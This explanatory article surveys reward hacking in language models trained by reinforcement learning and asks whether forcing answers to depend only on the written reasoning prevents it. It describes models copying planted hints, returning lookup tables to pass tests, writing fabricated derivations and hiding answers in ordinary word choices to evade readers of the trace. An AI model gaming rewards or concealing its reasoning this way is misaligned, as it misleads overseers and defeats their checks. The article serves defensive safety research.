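# Requiring a model's conclusions to pass through its evidence and reasoning: how far this protects against reward hacking

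## Reward hacking, shortcuts and the idea of mediation

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high reward in training without doing the task the reward is meant to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. It became a practical concern for language models once developers began using reinforcement learning to train them on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

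A model trained like this usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. If a shortcut produced the answer, the reasoning may have played no part in it, and will mislead anyone who reads it to learn how the model works. One proposed defence is to let the question influence the answer only through the written reasoning and, where the task calls for evidence, through the stated evidence as well.

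### Training against an automatic checker

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, the model samples several responses to a prompt, each with reasoning and a final answer. A checker gives each response a reward, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then changes the model's weights to make responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable. The checker can be a program that compares a numerical answer with the known solution, or a set of unit tests, which run code on given inputs and check the output.

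*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses r\*(x, y) for what developers want from response y to prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the reward they can compute. Training has access only to r̃. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards responses that raise r̃ and lower r\*. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A mathematical checker is also vulnerable, even though it makes no errors of taste, because it evaluates only the final answer, not the steps. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore earn the same score.

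Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, describe two kinds of loophole that allow reward hacking. The prompt or the environment may give the answer away, or the checker may accept responses it should reject. Both have happened outside the laboratory. Coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 looked ahead to later versions of a software project, which contained the fix they had to write. A system for optimizing graphics-processor code reached a hundredfold speed-up by bypassing the correctness check. In these cases, reading the written reasoning closely was enough to expose the exploit. What Wang, Joshi and colleagues call implicit hacking is harder to detect, because the reasoning looks sound and shows no trace of the exploit.

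### Two running examples

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, built a training task around each kind of opening.

In their arithmetic task, the model must calculate the result of a string of multiplications and divisions. The prompt also states that a Stanford professor guessed a certain number, and this guess is correct with probability 0.75. The reward is 1 for a numerically correct answer, so a model can earn it on about three-quarters of prompts by copying the guess, without doing any arithmetic. The checker rewards only correct answers, so the shortcut shows up only on the remaining quarter of prompts, or to someone who knows how the model reached its answers.

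In the code-repair task, the model receives a faulty program and some visible tests, and must return a corrected program. The reward depends on passing the visible tests. One program should report whether a small pattern occurs in a larger grid, but it reads the pattern incorrectly and its loops stop in the wrong place. Its eight visible tests each pair an input with the expected "Yes" or "No". The model can fix the program or return a lookup table, which is a list of instructions of the form "if the input is case 1, return Yes". The table passes all eight tests but fails on almost any other input, and a comment in the prompt forbids it. Jia and colleagues use hidden tests to tell the two kinds of program apart, but these tests do not affect the reward.

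The professor's guess and the visible tests are both shortcuts, meaning features of the prompt or environment that let a model earn reward without solving the task.

### Prompt, trace and answer

Let P stand for the prompt, C for the reasoning trace (the text between prompt and answer, also known as the chain of thought) and A for the final answer. A causal graph has an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. For a language model it has two routes from the prompt to the answer:

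P → C → A

P → A

An ordinary model can draw on the prompt directly as well as through the reasoning trace, because it computes each token of the answer from everything that precedes it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reasoning need not cause the answer, even though the model samples it first. The AI developer Anthropic likewise sees no specific reason why a reported chain of thought must match the process behind the answer.

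Mediation means that the prompt affects the answer only through the trace, with no direct arrow P → A. Any influence along that arrow is a bypass. A mediation constraint is any rule, mask, training loss or reward meant to produce mediation.

Finding out which route carries an influence requires intervening, which means setting a variable to a chosen value instead of just observing its value. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates these routes with discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect their qualifications, which in turn affect whether they get the job. A court disregards that path and asks whether the employer would have decided differently if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else the same. This is the direct effect. The indirect, or mediated, effect is the change in the hiring decision when the applicant's sex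 stays the same but their qualifications are changed to what they would have been under the other sex.

The same swap works on the arithmetic task. Let p be a prompt without the professor's line and p′ the same prompt with a wrong guess added, and let c and c′ be the traces that the model writes in response to each. What matters is the probability that the model gives the guessed number as its answer:

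direct effect = Pr(guess | p′, c) − Pr(guess | p, c)

mediated effect = Pr(guess | p, c′) − Pr(guess | p, c)

To measure the direct effect, the tester adds the guess but keeps the trace produced without it. To measure the mediated effect, the tester leaves out the guess but pastes in the trace produced with it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies both formulas to multiple-choice questions.

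A direct effect of zero does not rule out a bypass, as another of Pearl's examples shows. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug shows no direct effect if one holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, but it does if one gives the patient aspirin. A model could behave the same way. If it falls back on the professor only when its own derivation breaks down, a tester who holds a complete derivation in place will find no bypass.

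Stated in terms of probability, mediation means that A and P are conditionally independent given C:

Pr(A | P, C) = Pr(A | C)

Once the trace is known, the prompt is of no further help in predicting the answer.

### Three properties of a trace

Jia and colleagues divide what one would want of a trace into sufficiency, completeness and necessity.

A trace C is sufficient if it determines the answer A, so that the conditional entropy H(A | C) is low. This is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy.

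A trace is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known, so that I(P; A | C) is near 0. The conditional mutual information, I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C), is the number of bits by which the prompt reduces the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace. It equals zero exactly when the conditional independence above holds.

A trace is necessary if changing it changes the answer. To establish this, someone has to alter the trace and see what happens to the answer, because transcripts alone are not enough, however many there are.

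Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent. Small cases bear this out, with one qualification.

A model might copy the professor's number into the last line of its trace but take its answer directly from the prompt. The answer can then be predicted exactly from the trace, and the prompt adds no information, so both information measures are zero. But changing the number in the trace does not change the answer, so the trace is sufficient and complete but not necessary. If a model instead answers "Yes" or "No" at random with equal probability, regardless of the prompt and the trace, its trace is trivially complete because the prompt does not help predict the answer. The trace is not sufficient, because a full bit of uncertainty remains, and it is not necessary, because changing it does not affect the answer. A trace can also be necessary without being sufficient or complete.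 For example, the trace might give the size of the result, 42, while the model takes the sign from the professor's guess, which is positive half the time. Changing 42 to 43 in the trace changes the answer, but the sign can be predicted only from the prompt.

The qualification concerns traces that are sufficient but incomplete. By the formula above, I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C), so a trace that strictly determines the answer is automatically complete. Sufficient but incomplete traces are possible only because Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by a separate reference model's uncertainty about the answer after it reads the trace. If a trace correctly derives 42 but the model that wrote it follows the professor and answers 17, the measured uncertainty is close to zero even though the prompt still decides the answer.

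The copying model also shows why a low I(P; A | C) does not prove that the direct arrow is absent. In that model the direct arrow alone determines the answer, but the measure is zero because the trace happens to contain the same number. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019), in a paper also titled *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explain that, more generally, conditional mutual information is only a lower bound on the strength of a causal arrow under one standard definition. The arrow may therefore be stronger than the measure indicates, and finding out requires an intervention.

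### From source to conclusion

So far the trace has been a single block. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, split reasoning into two steps: identifying the facts and rules that bear on a question, then using them to reach a conclusion. Where the facts come from outside the model, the graph grows longer:

source → stated evidence → inference → conclusion

The source might be a document, an image or a table of data. In the code-repair task it is the faulty program and whatever the program does when it runs. The stated evidence and the inference together make up C, and the conclusion is A. For the conclusion to deserve trust, one would want four things:

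1. The evidence is real: what the trace reports is present in the source.
2. The inference is valid: the conclusion follows from the evidence.
3. The conclusion depends only on the evidence and the inference.
4. The reward matches the true goal.

A mediation constraint acts directly on dependence, the third item in the list. Dependence can hold perfectly while the others fail. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with the correct answer placed in front of the question, where it could pass for a problem number. One problem was to count the ways a student can arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions, and the answer is 48. In the trace they reproduce, the model multiplies 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 and gives the product as 48, when it is 96. If the model then took its answer from the last line of the trace, it did not bypass the trace at that step, but the inference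 was still invalid. This is a fabricated derivation, a trace written to lead to an answer that a shortcut had already supplied.

The lookup table fails for a different reason. Suppose the trace openly lists the eight test inputs with their expected outputs and proposes to return the matching output for each input. The evidence is real, the plan passes the tests, and the program depends on nothing else. Only the reward is at fault, because it is given for passing eight tests when the developers wanted a working program. A reader of the trace would at least see what the model is doing, so this is a disclosed shortcut.

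### How the trace came to be treated as a cause

Prompting models to reason step by step became common in 2022, and many people took the resulting text as an explanation of the answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested this by adding text to the prompt that suggested a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the models' answers shifted markedly towards the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention it. The professor in the arithmetic task is based on this experiment.

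Lanham and colleagues intervened on the trace itself by cutting it short after every sentence and asking for the answer at once. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests. On three tests of school science, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. A likely reason is that the model needed the trace for algebra but could manage without it elsewhere. Reasoning raised its accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, while its accuracy on the easiest science test was 96% either way. Need cannot fully explain the results, though, because answers on a test of logical reasoning depended on the trace more than those on any test except AQuA, even though reasoning improved accuracy there by only about one percentage point. A companion paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness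 of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), found that answers depended more on the stated reasoning when the model broke a question into sub-questions and answered each separately.

Paul and colleagues then explicitly applied Pearl's framework, treating the trace as the mediator between problem and answer. They examined twelve models and again found large differences between tasks. When given altered reasoning that pointed to a different answer, GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time. On grade-school mathematics, replacing the reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 percentage points, while replacing the problem lowered it by 1 point. For GPT-4, replacing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 21 points and replacing the problem lowered it by 30. The more capable model relied less on the trace and more on the problem. Paul and colleagues also used the framework to develop FRODO, a method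 that trains small models to follow their own reasoning.

Later work has complicated the early findings without overturning them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but still produce reasoning that hides a bias or skips a gap, even in response to ordinary questions. Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test itself, because a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete and still be the route by which the hint acted. They tested three small models with a professor's suggestion as the hint, and separated the effect mediated by the trace from the direct effect. The mediated effect was above zero in every model and on every task, even though the traces did not acknowledge the hint, and the direct effect was often about as large. These figures need some caution, because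 the automatic judge that decided whether a trace acknowledged the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Still, they suggest that both routes often operate at once, and they make it hard to treat a trace's omission of the hint as proof that the hint bypassed the reasoning. Jia and colleagues start from the same graph and change the reinforcement-learning update to discourage the direct route.

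## Theory: why a reward for the final answer favours shortcuts

A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on the reasoning trace, but training on that reward still reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct answer. This improves the reasoning only if better reasoning leads to correct answers more often. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 cover cases where a shortcut weakens that link.

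### How an answer-only reward acts on the trace

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, a method for training models to reason about the next word of a text, split the effect of such a reward into two parts. Let A\* be the right answer and g(A, A\*) the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the model's answer A. The model writes the trace first and the answer second, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

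Pr(C, A | P) = Pr(C | P) × Pr(A | P, C)

The policy gradient is the change in the weights that raises the expected reward fastest. To compute it, the algorithm multiplies each response's reward by ∇log Pr(C, A | P), the direction of change that makes this response more probable, and averages over responses. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient is the sum of two terms:

answer term = E[g(A, A\*) × ∇log Pr(A | P, C)]

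trace term = E[Q(P, C) × ∇log Pr(C | P)]

E is the average over responses, and Q(P, C) is the expected reward once the model has written the trace C.

Suppose the model's answer depends only on the prompt, not on the trace. Every possible trace for that prompt then has the same Q, which factors out of the average and leaves E[∇log Pr(C | P)]. This expectation is zero because the probabilities of all possible traces add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. The trace term is therefore zero, and accuracy can keep rising through the answer term while nothing in the reward improves the reasoning.

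Suppose the professor's guess is right on one prompt in the arithmetic task, and the model gives that guess in 80% of its responses and a wrong number in the rest, regardless of what it has derived. Training reinforces the responses that copied the guess, including their reasoning traces. But sound derivations are no more common in those responses than in the others, so the changes to the trace cancel out over many samples. In any one batch they cancel only roughly, so the trace drifts at random.

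Shen and colleagues conclude that some policies earn the maximum reward with an arbitrary trace, even one unrelated to the prompt. This assumes the model can reach the right answer without writing out its reasoning. On a hard problem with no shortcut, it usually cannot, so traces that make progress towards the answer have a higher expected reward (Q). When there is a shortcut, the model can earn the reward without making that progress.

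Their other bypass theorem concerns a reward that does look at the trace. A second model, the scorer, reads the trace, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it then gives to the right answer. If the scorer reads the prompt as well, and makes perfect use of what it reads, the trace adds nothing, because the model wrote the trace from the prompt alone:

Pr(A\* | P, C) = Pr(A\* | P)

Every trace earns the same reward, so the gradient for the trace is again zero. This result depends on the assumption of perfect use. A real scorer may be unable to work through a long string of multiplications by itself, so a correct derivation would help it even though the derivation adds no information to the prompt.

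BOW shows the scorer only the trace. If the scorer's probabilities are well calibrated and the reward is logarithmic, training then reduces I(A\*; P | C), the information about the right answer that is in the prompt but missing from the trace. BOW's actual reward, however, is the plain probability. Completeness, as Jia and colleagues define it, concerns the model's own answer rather than the right one. Shen and colleagues explicitly allow the trace to restate the prompt, so a trace that only repeated the professor's guess could still score well.

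*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a method, OM-GRPO, that masks the answer tokens in the update. This in effect drops the answer term, so the reward acts only on the reasoning. In the paper's algebra example, a model trained without masking derives one result and reports another, while a model trained with it reports the result it derived. The paper concludes that masking makes the answer a consequence of the trace, but the decomposition supports only the weaker claim that masking stops training from directly reinforcing answers read off the prompt. The model can still read the prompt when it answers, and if it already ignores its trace, the remaining term, for the reasoning, is also zero.

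### The shortcut theorem

An arbitrary trace is possible under these theorems, but they do not show that training leads to one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, try to supply the missing step. They treat a prompt as a mixture of noise and two features. One is the causal feature, here T, the logical structure that a solver must work through to derive the answer. The other is the shortcut feature S, a pattern that goes with the right answer only in the training data. Their theorem has two assumptions:

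1. On the training data, the reward R is independent of the causal feature once the shortcut feature is known: R ⊥ T | S.
2. The shortcut feature is much easier to learn than the causal one. The measure is the number of examples needed to learn each to a given accuracy, starting from random weights.

Under these assumptions, training on outcomes allows an internal representation Z\* that is roughly a function of S alone and still earns close to the full reward. Z\* contains no information about T beyond what S provides, which can be written as I(Z\*; T | S) = 0.

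"Admits" means that such a solution exists. This follows from the first assumption alone, since if S is enough to earn the reward, some function of S earns it. The equation adds little, because it is true of every function of S. Chen and colleagues also claim that training is biased towards this solution. That claim needs the second assumption and a further premise, that gradient descent tends to find the easier of two solutions with equal reward. They cite earlier work on this simplicity bias but do not analyse the course of training. They present the theorem as showing the "inevitability" of the collapse into shortcuts, but they argue only for a tendency.

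How far the first assumption holds depends on the task. It holds exactly when the right answer appears before every question, as in the experiments by Wang, Joshi and colleagues. It fails in the arithmetic task, where copying the professor earns 0.75 on average and correct arithmetic earns 1, so the causal feature adds a good deal. A model may still copy the guess there because the arithmetic is too hard for it, but the theorem does not cover that case. The second assumption is doubtful for language models in general, because it counts training examples starting from random weights, while a language model has already learned much of its arithmetic before reinforcement learning begins. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may weaken where the causal feature is comparatively simple.

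They also bound how much more training data can help. Let η be the share of problem types on which the training shortcut, such as copying an answer printed before the problem, still gives right answers, and let δ be the smallest average loss on the rest. A model that relies entirely on the shortcut then has an expected loss of at least (1 − η)δ on new problems, however many training examples it has seen.

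*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) contains a theorem that points the other way. Let p be the share of a model's traces on some prompt that are correct, α the probability that a correct trace leads to the right answer, and β the same probability for an incorrect trace. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β, which a correct trace beats by (1 − p)(α − β). GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so for large groups the expected advantage of a correct trace, the weight GRPO gives it in the update, approaches

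(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

This is positive whenever α is greater than β. The paper assumes that it is, arguing that pretraining has taught the model something about which conclusions follow from which premises. Under that assumption, rewarding only the final answer would make correct reasoning more common.

The two theorems rest on different assumptions about α − β. Suppose 40% of the traces on an arithmetic prompt are correct, and the professor's guess happens to be right. If the model always reports what it derived, α is 1, β is 0 and a correct trace has an advantage of about 1.22. If the model falls back on the guess after half of its wrong derivations, β rises to 0.5 and the advantage drops to about 0.65. If it falls back every time, correct and incorrect traces receive the same reward and the advantage disappears, as in Shen and colleagues' bypass case. The optimistic theorem comes with the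 expectation that β will fall during training, but there is no reason to expect this where a shortcut is available, because the answer term reinforces the fallback each time it works.

### Whether a reward for each step excludes the shortcut

The obvious response to unchecked reasoning is to check it with a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a trace. Chen and colleagues argue that no optimal solution uses the shortcut under such a reward, although the shortcut is among the best solutions under an outcome reward. The shortcut supplies the final answer but no information about the steps in between, so a model that relies on it has to invent them. These invented steps fail the check, and the model loses reward at each one.

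Their experiment fits this. They took 472 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them under altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. They then compared models trained with an outcome reward and with a step reward (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | Outcome reward: normal rules | Outcome reward: altered rules | Step reward: normal rules | Step reward: altered rules |
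|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0 | 38.1 | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2 | 43.6 | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4 | 22.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |

The step reward barely changes accuracy under normal rules but raises it by 15 to 30 points under altered ones. Outcome reward may have created the weakness under altered rules or merely left it in place. The shortcut in the test is the ordinary order of operations, which the models learned in pretraining, and the comparison does not include the models before reward training. Models trained on outcomes also often restated the new rule and then calculated by the old one. This is an invalid inference visible in the trace, not evidence that the models bypassed their written reasoning.

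The theorem assumes that the shortcut cannot produce steps that pass the check, which is close to assuming its conclusion. A model that already has the answer can write steps towards it, so the assumption holds only if the checker rejects those steps. An error such as 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48 is easy to detect, but *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows a process reward model giving 0.973 to a step that requires x to be at least 5 and at most −5. The search that relied on this score reached a wrong answer.

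Chen and colleagues reply that the checker need not be perfect, as long as its blind spots do not overlap with the model's shortcuts. They state this without proof, but reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever the checker accepts, so even if the two do not overlap at first, training tends to make them overlap.

Even a perfect checker couldn't ensure that the model's final answer comes from its reasoning. A model could derive 42 correctly, collect the reward for every step, and then copy its final answer from the professor's line.

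*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that a reward model trained on step labels was much better than one trained on outcomes at picking the best of 500 solutions, but selection puts less pressure on a reward model than training against it does. Part of the advantage also arose because checking only the final answer rewards solutions that reach it by wrong reasoning. Outcome labels from a large process reward model worked noticeably better than labels from checking the final answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, given data that cover the relevant behaviour, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That result concerns how much data a learner needs, so it does not help when a model can earn the full outcome reward without doing the task.

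### Correcting the reward model instead

Song and colleagues use causal reasoning too, but on a different arrow. They ask why a process reward model gives an impossible step 0.973, and blame confounding. Features of style, such as the length of a step or a stock phrase, influence how the reasoning reads, and annotators tended to give higher marks to reasoning that had them. Style is thus a common cause of the reasoning X and the score Y, and the reward model learns to reward style. A standard correction, backdoor adjustment, averages the score over the possible styles z:

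ordinary score = Σ E[Y | X, z] × Pr(z | X)

adjusted score = Σ E[Y | X, z] × Pr(z)

The ordinary score weights each style by how likely it is given the reasoning step, while the adjusted score weights it by how common it is overall. Writing a step in a favoured style therefore doesn't raise its adjusted score.

To find the styles, Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the reward model. These small networks represent a model's internal activity using a few active features at a time. They hand-labelled wrong steps that had received high scores and picked out the features unusually active on them. To correct the scores, they set those features to a range of values in turn and averaged the results. Searching with the corrected scores raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The scores of the wrongly favoured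 steps fell by only about 0.04 on average, so a step at 0.973 would still score high.

Causal Reward Adjustment changes which reasoning traces score well, but it doesn't change the model that writes them. A mediation constraint changes what the answer depends on. A model could earn an unbiased score for a sound trace and still take its answer directly from the prompt, and training could use a biased score even if the model's answer depends entirely on its trace.

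### Direct effects and hidden common causes

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, prove that outcome reward also limits what a model can learn about causes in the world. In one example, a robot finds that items on red shelves fall more often and learns to avoid red. The true cause is vibration from a conveyor belt, and shelves near the belt are more often red.

Suppose half the shelves stand near the belt. Items fall from these shelves 50% of the time and from the others 10% of the time. Red shelves make up 80% of those near the belt and 20% of the others. Items therefore fall from red shelves 42% of the time and from other shelves 18% of the time. If someone painted shelves red at random, the rate for red shelves would be 30%, the same as for shelves in general. Records of colour and accidents are consistent with either a direct effect of colour or a hidden common cause,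 and only the random repainting can show which is right.

The separation theorem generalises this point. Suppose two observed variables, X and Y, share a hidden common cause, and X has no direct effect on Y. If a learner can represent a direct effect and its reward depends only on X and Y, the reward gives it no signal to rule that effect out. A learner that also records what happens when it sets X itself will eventually reject the direct effect.

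The theorem applies only under narrow conditions, starting with a graph of this one shape. The positive half requires faithfulness, which means that no influences cancel so exactly that a causal link leaves no statistical sign. The learner must also be able to set X independently of X's usual causes, and the guarantee holds only in the limit of many episodes. The negative half assumes that the learner watches passively, which is often untrue in reinforcement learning. A robot that tried shelves of every colour at random, both near the belt and away from it, would obtain the interventional data from its own rewards. The theorem also does not cover a reward based on an answer key to the causal question, since "red shelves cause falls" would be marked wrong.

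Chang and Geng ran a simulation built to meet the theorem's conditions. After 500 episodes, the outcome-only learner assigned a probability of 0.99 to a direct effect, while the learner with interventional records had lowered it to 0.01 within about 50 episodes. The outcome-only learner had no access to the records that settle the question, so the simulation illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. Chang and Geng did not train a language model with their reward.

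For a reasoning model, the theorem is most useful as an analogy. The prompt corresponds to the belt, the trace to the colour and the answer to the accident. The trace and the answer agree because both come from the prompt, and a reward that checks only the answer does not favour a model in which the trace produces the answer. Unlike the belt, however, the prompt is not hidden, and a developer can edit the trace, which corresponds to repainting the shelf.

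### Removing an incentive from a causal diagram

The idea of training a system so that its actions affect its reward through some causal paths and not others is older than reasoning models. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) represent an agent's situation as a causal graph whose nodes are the agent's decisions, the utilities it maximises, and facts about the world. The graph alone shows which facts the agent may have an incentive to observe or control. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable, meaning a reason to influence it as a means to reward, exactly when a directed path runs from its action through that variable to its utility. The arrows must match the true causal relationships, because two diagrams can assign the same probabilities under every policy but imply different incentives. *Agent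 Incentives* (2021) gives examples of such pairs.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses this to remove an incentive. Its main example is a system that recommends content and can earn clicks by changing what its users want. The paper calls preferences a delicate state, meaning that it is hard to write down a reward for the right ones and that deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. A path-specific objective counts only the effect of an action that does not pass through the delicate state. To compute it, one evaluates the action with the user's preferences set to what they would have been under a default action.

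Suppose a neutral article, the default, earns 10 clicks. An inflammatory one earns 9 and makes the user angry enough to click 5 more times the next day. Under an ordinary objective, the inflammatory article scores higher, 14 to 10. If the objective instead holds the user's mood at its default, the extra 5 clicks do not count and the neutral article scores higher, 10 to 9. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the graph behind this second objective contains no path from the action through the delicate state (here, the user's mood), and so there is no incentive to control that state.

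In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with penalising any change in the user's preferences. The penalty would give a system a reason to keep the user from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives the system no reason to push preferences either way, though it may still change them by accident, and the method does nothing against echo chambers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm, and they know of no way to prove this for a given system. Experiments cannot in general identify the quantities the method needs, except for effects over a single time step, so a developer has to rely on a causal model of the user.

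In a reasoning model, the path to exclude is the direct one from prompt to answer. A developer would keep the trace, replace the real prompt with a default one, and reward the answer the model then gives. Measurement is much easier here than with users' preferences, because a developer can run the model on any combination of prompt and trace. The problem of side effects remains, because although this objective doesn't reward the model for bypassing the trace, the model can still use the real prompt directly if it sees that prompt when answering.

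## Theory: what mediation rules out and what it leaves open

Under perfect mediation, any information the answer takes from the prompt must also be present in the reasoning trace, so a model cannot use a shortcut without leaving some mark of it there. But readers may not recognise the mark, and the reasoning around it may be unsound.

### The data-processing argument

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call a reasoning process faithful when the prompt and the answer are conditionally independent given the trace, which is the condition for mediation. The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, follows from it. Let I(P; A) be the mutual information between prompt and answer, meaning the number of bits that one gives about the other. The information that the trace and the answer together give about the prompt can be split in two ways:

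I(P; C) + I(P; A | C) = I(P; A) + I(P; C | A)

Under perfect mediation I(P; A | C) is zero. I(P; C | A) cannot be negative, so

I(P; A) ≤ I(P; C)

For reward hacking, the part of the prompt that matters is the shortcut. In the arithmetic task, let G be the professor's guess and X the expression to calculate. Correct arithmetic agrees with the professor on three-quarters of prompts, so the answer is correlated with the guess even if the model ignores it. Holding the expression fixed removes this coincidence, and the same argument gives

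I(G; A | X) ≤ I(G; C | X)

If a model always answers with the professor's guess, anyone who knows the expression can tell from the answer whether the guess was right. At odds of three to one, this is 0.81 bits of information. Under mediation, that information can reach the answer only through the trace, so the trace must contain at least 0.81 bits about the guess. If the model writes its derivation without using the guess, the trace contains no information about the guess, and the answer cannot depend on it.

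When mediation is imperfect, I(P; A) can exceed I(P; C) by at most I(P; A | C). This bound is an average over prompts, so it can be small even when a bypass fully decides a few answers. Suppose a model takes its yes-or-no answer from the trace on 99% of prompts, and on the other 1% leaves the trace undecided and takes the answer from the prompt. If "Yes" and "No" are equally likely on that 1%, I(P; A | C) is only 0.01 bits.

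The inequality also applies only to whatever carries information from the prompt to the answer. With some attention masks, this includes the model's internal states at the trace's positions as well as the words of the trace.

### Information that is present but not stated, valid or true

Mutual information does not depend on how the trace is written. If a model wrote every trace in a cipher that it could decode when answering, every quantity above would stay the same, though no one else could read the trace. A model could also hide the information in ordinary-looking text (steganography). In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) removed the question before the model answered, and they accept that a model could in principle get around this constraint in such ways. They expect that a penalty on traces that are improbable under the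 original model will discourage this, as will the tendency of gradient descent to find easier solutions.

The penalty discourages strange text but does little to discourage a code made of ordinary word choices. Suppose the original model would begin a sentence with "so" or "therefore" equally often. A model that always uses "so" for "Yes" and "therefore" for "No" incurs a penalty proportional to ln 2, or about 0.69. If the original model would also have announced "Yes" or "No" equally often, announcing the answer openly incurs the same penalty. The argument against such a code therefore depends mostly on how hard the code is to learn. A language model can already answer from the text "the answer is Yes", but it would have to learn to write the code and to answer from it at the same time.

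A trace can also state the answer openly without any reasoning. The line "42" fully mediates the answer if the model reads its answer from that line. Wang, Yao and colleagues warn that forcing the trace alone to determine the answer from the start of training may produce traces that "simply reveal the answer". Viteri and colleagues claim only that their constraint makes the trace sufficient. The model could still work out the answer while reading the question and write the reasoning afterwards. They think this is unlikely on hard problems, because reading the question does not give the model enough computation to solve them. That argument does not hold when the prompt contains a shortcut such as the professor's guess, because the model can copy the guess without doing any arithmetic.

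Mediation also does not ensure that the trace matches anything outside it. In the code-repair task, a model might write that the program returned "No" on the third test without having run the program. Its answer could depend entirely on that statement even if the statement is false.

### Four policies compared

An illustrative calculation shows how these gaps affect training. Suppose the professor's guess is right 75% of the time, the model's own arithmetic succeeds 60% of the time, and the two are independent. The model can follow one of four policies:

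| Policy | What the trace contains | Average reward without mediation | Average reward with perfect mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solving | A genuine derivation and its result | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Silent shortcut | A genuine derivation, while the answer comes from the professor | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Disclosed shortcut | A statement that the model will use the professor's guess | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fabricated derivation | Invented steps that end in the professor's number | 0.75 | 0.75 |

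Mediation changes the reward only for the silent shortcut. The unstated guess can no longer affect the answer, so the model has to report the result of its own derivation and earns 0.60. Policies that do no arithmetic still earn the highest available reward, 0.75. The disclosed shortcut and the fabricated derivation earn the same reward, so which one a model learns will depend on what it tended to write beforehand.

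More generally, let h be the probability that the guess is right and s the probability that honest solving succeeds. In this example, honest solving earns the most when s is greater than h, with or without mediation, so mediation alone never makes honest solving the best policy when it otherwise wouldn't be.

Both surviving shortcuts also pass the tests of sufficiency, completeness and necessity. If the trace contains "I will use the professor's guess, 42", the trace is enough to determine the answer, and the prompt adds no further information about it. Changing 42 to 43 in the trace changes the answer. The same is true of a fabricated derivation whose last line is 42.

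Two finer tests would still not reliably separate the two policies. Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with a separate reference model, and a capable one might give a lower score to a derivation that contains an obvious error. That would catch a clumsy fabrication but not a careful one. A tester could also alter an early step instead of the last line. If the answer stays the same, the early steps did not affect it. But this could also happen with a model that derives its result honestly, because it may still read the answer from the last line.

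### Adding a step checker

Now suppose a checker reads each trace and withholds the reward when it finds a shortcut. It rejects every disclosed shortcut and catches a fabricated derivation with probability d, whether or not the guess is right. It never rejects an honest attempt. The disclosed shortcut now earns nothing, and the fabricated derivation earns 0.75(1 − d). Honest solving wins when

0.75(1 − d) < 0.60

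which means that d must exceed 0.2. A checker that misses most fabrications would be good enough.

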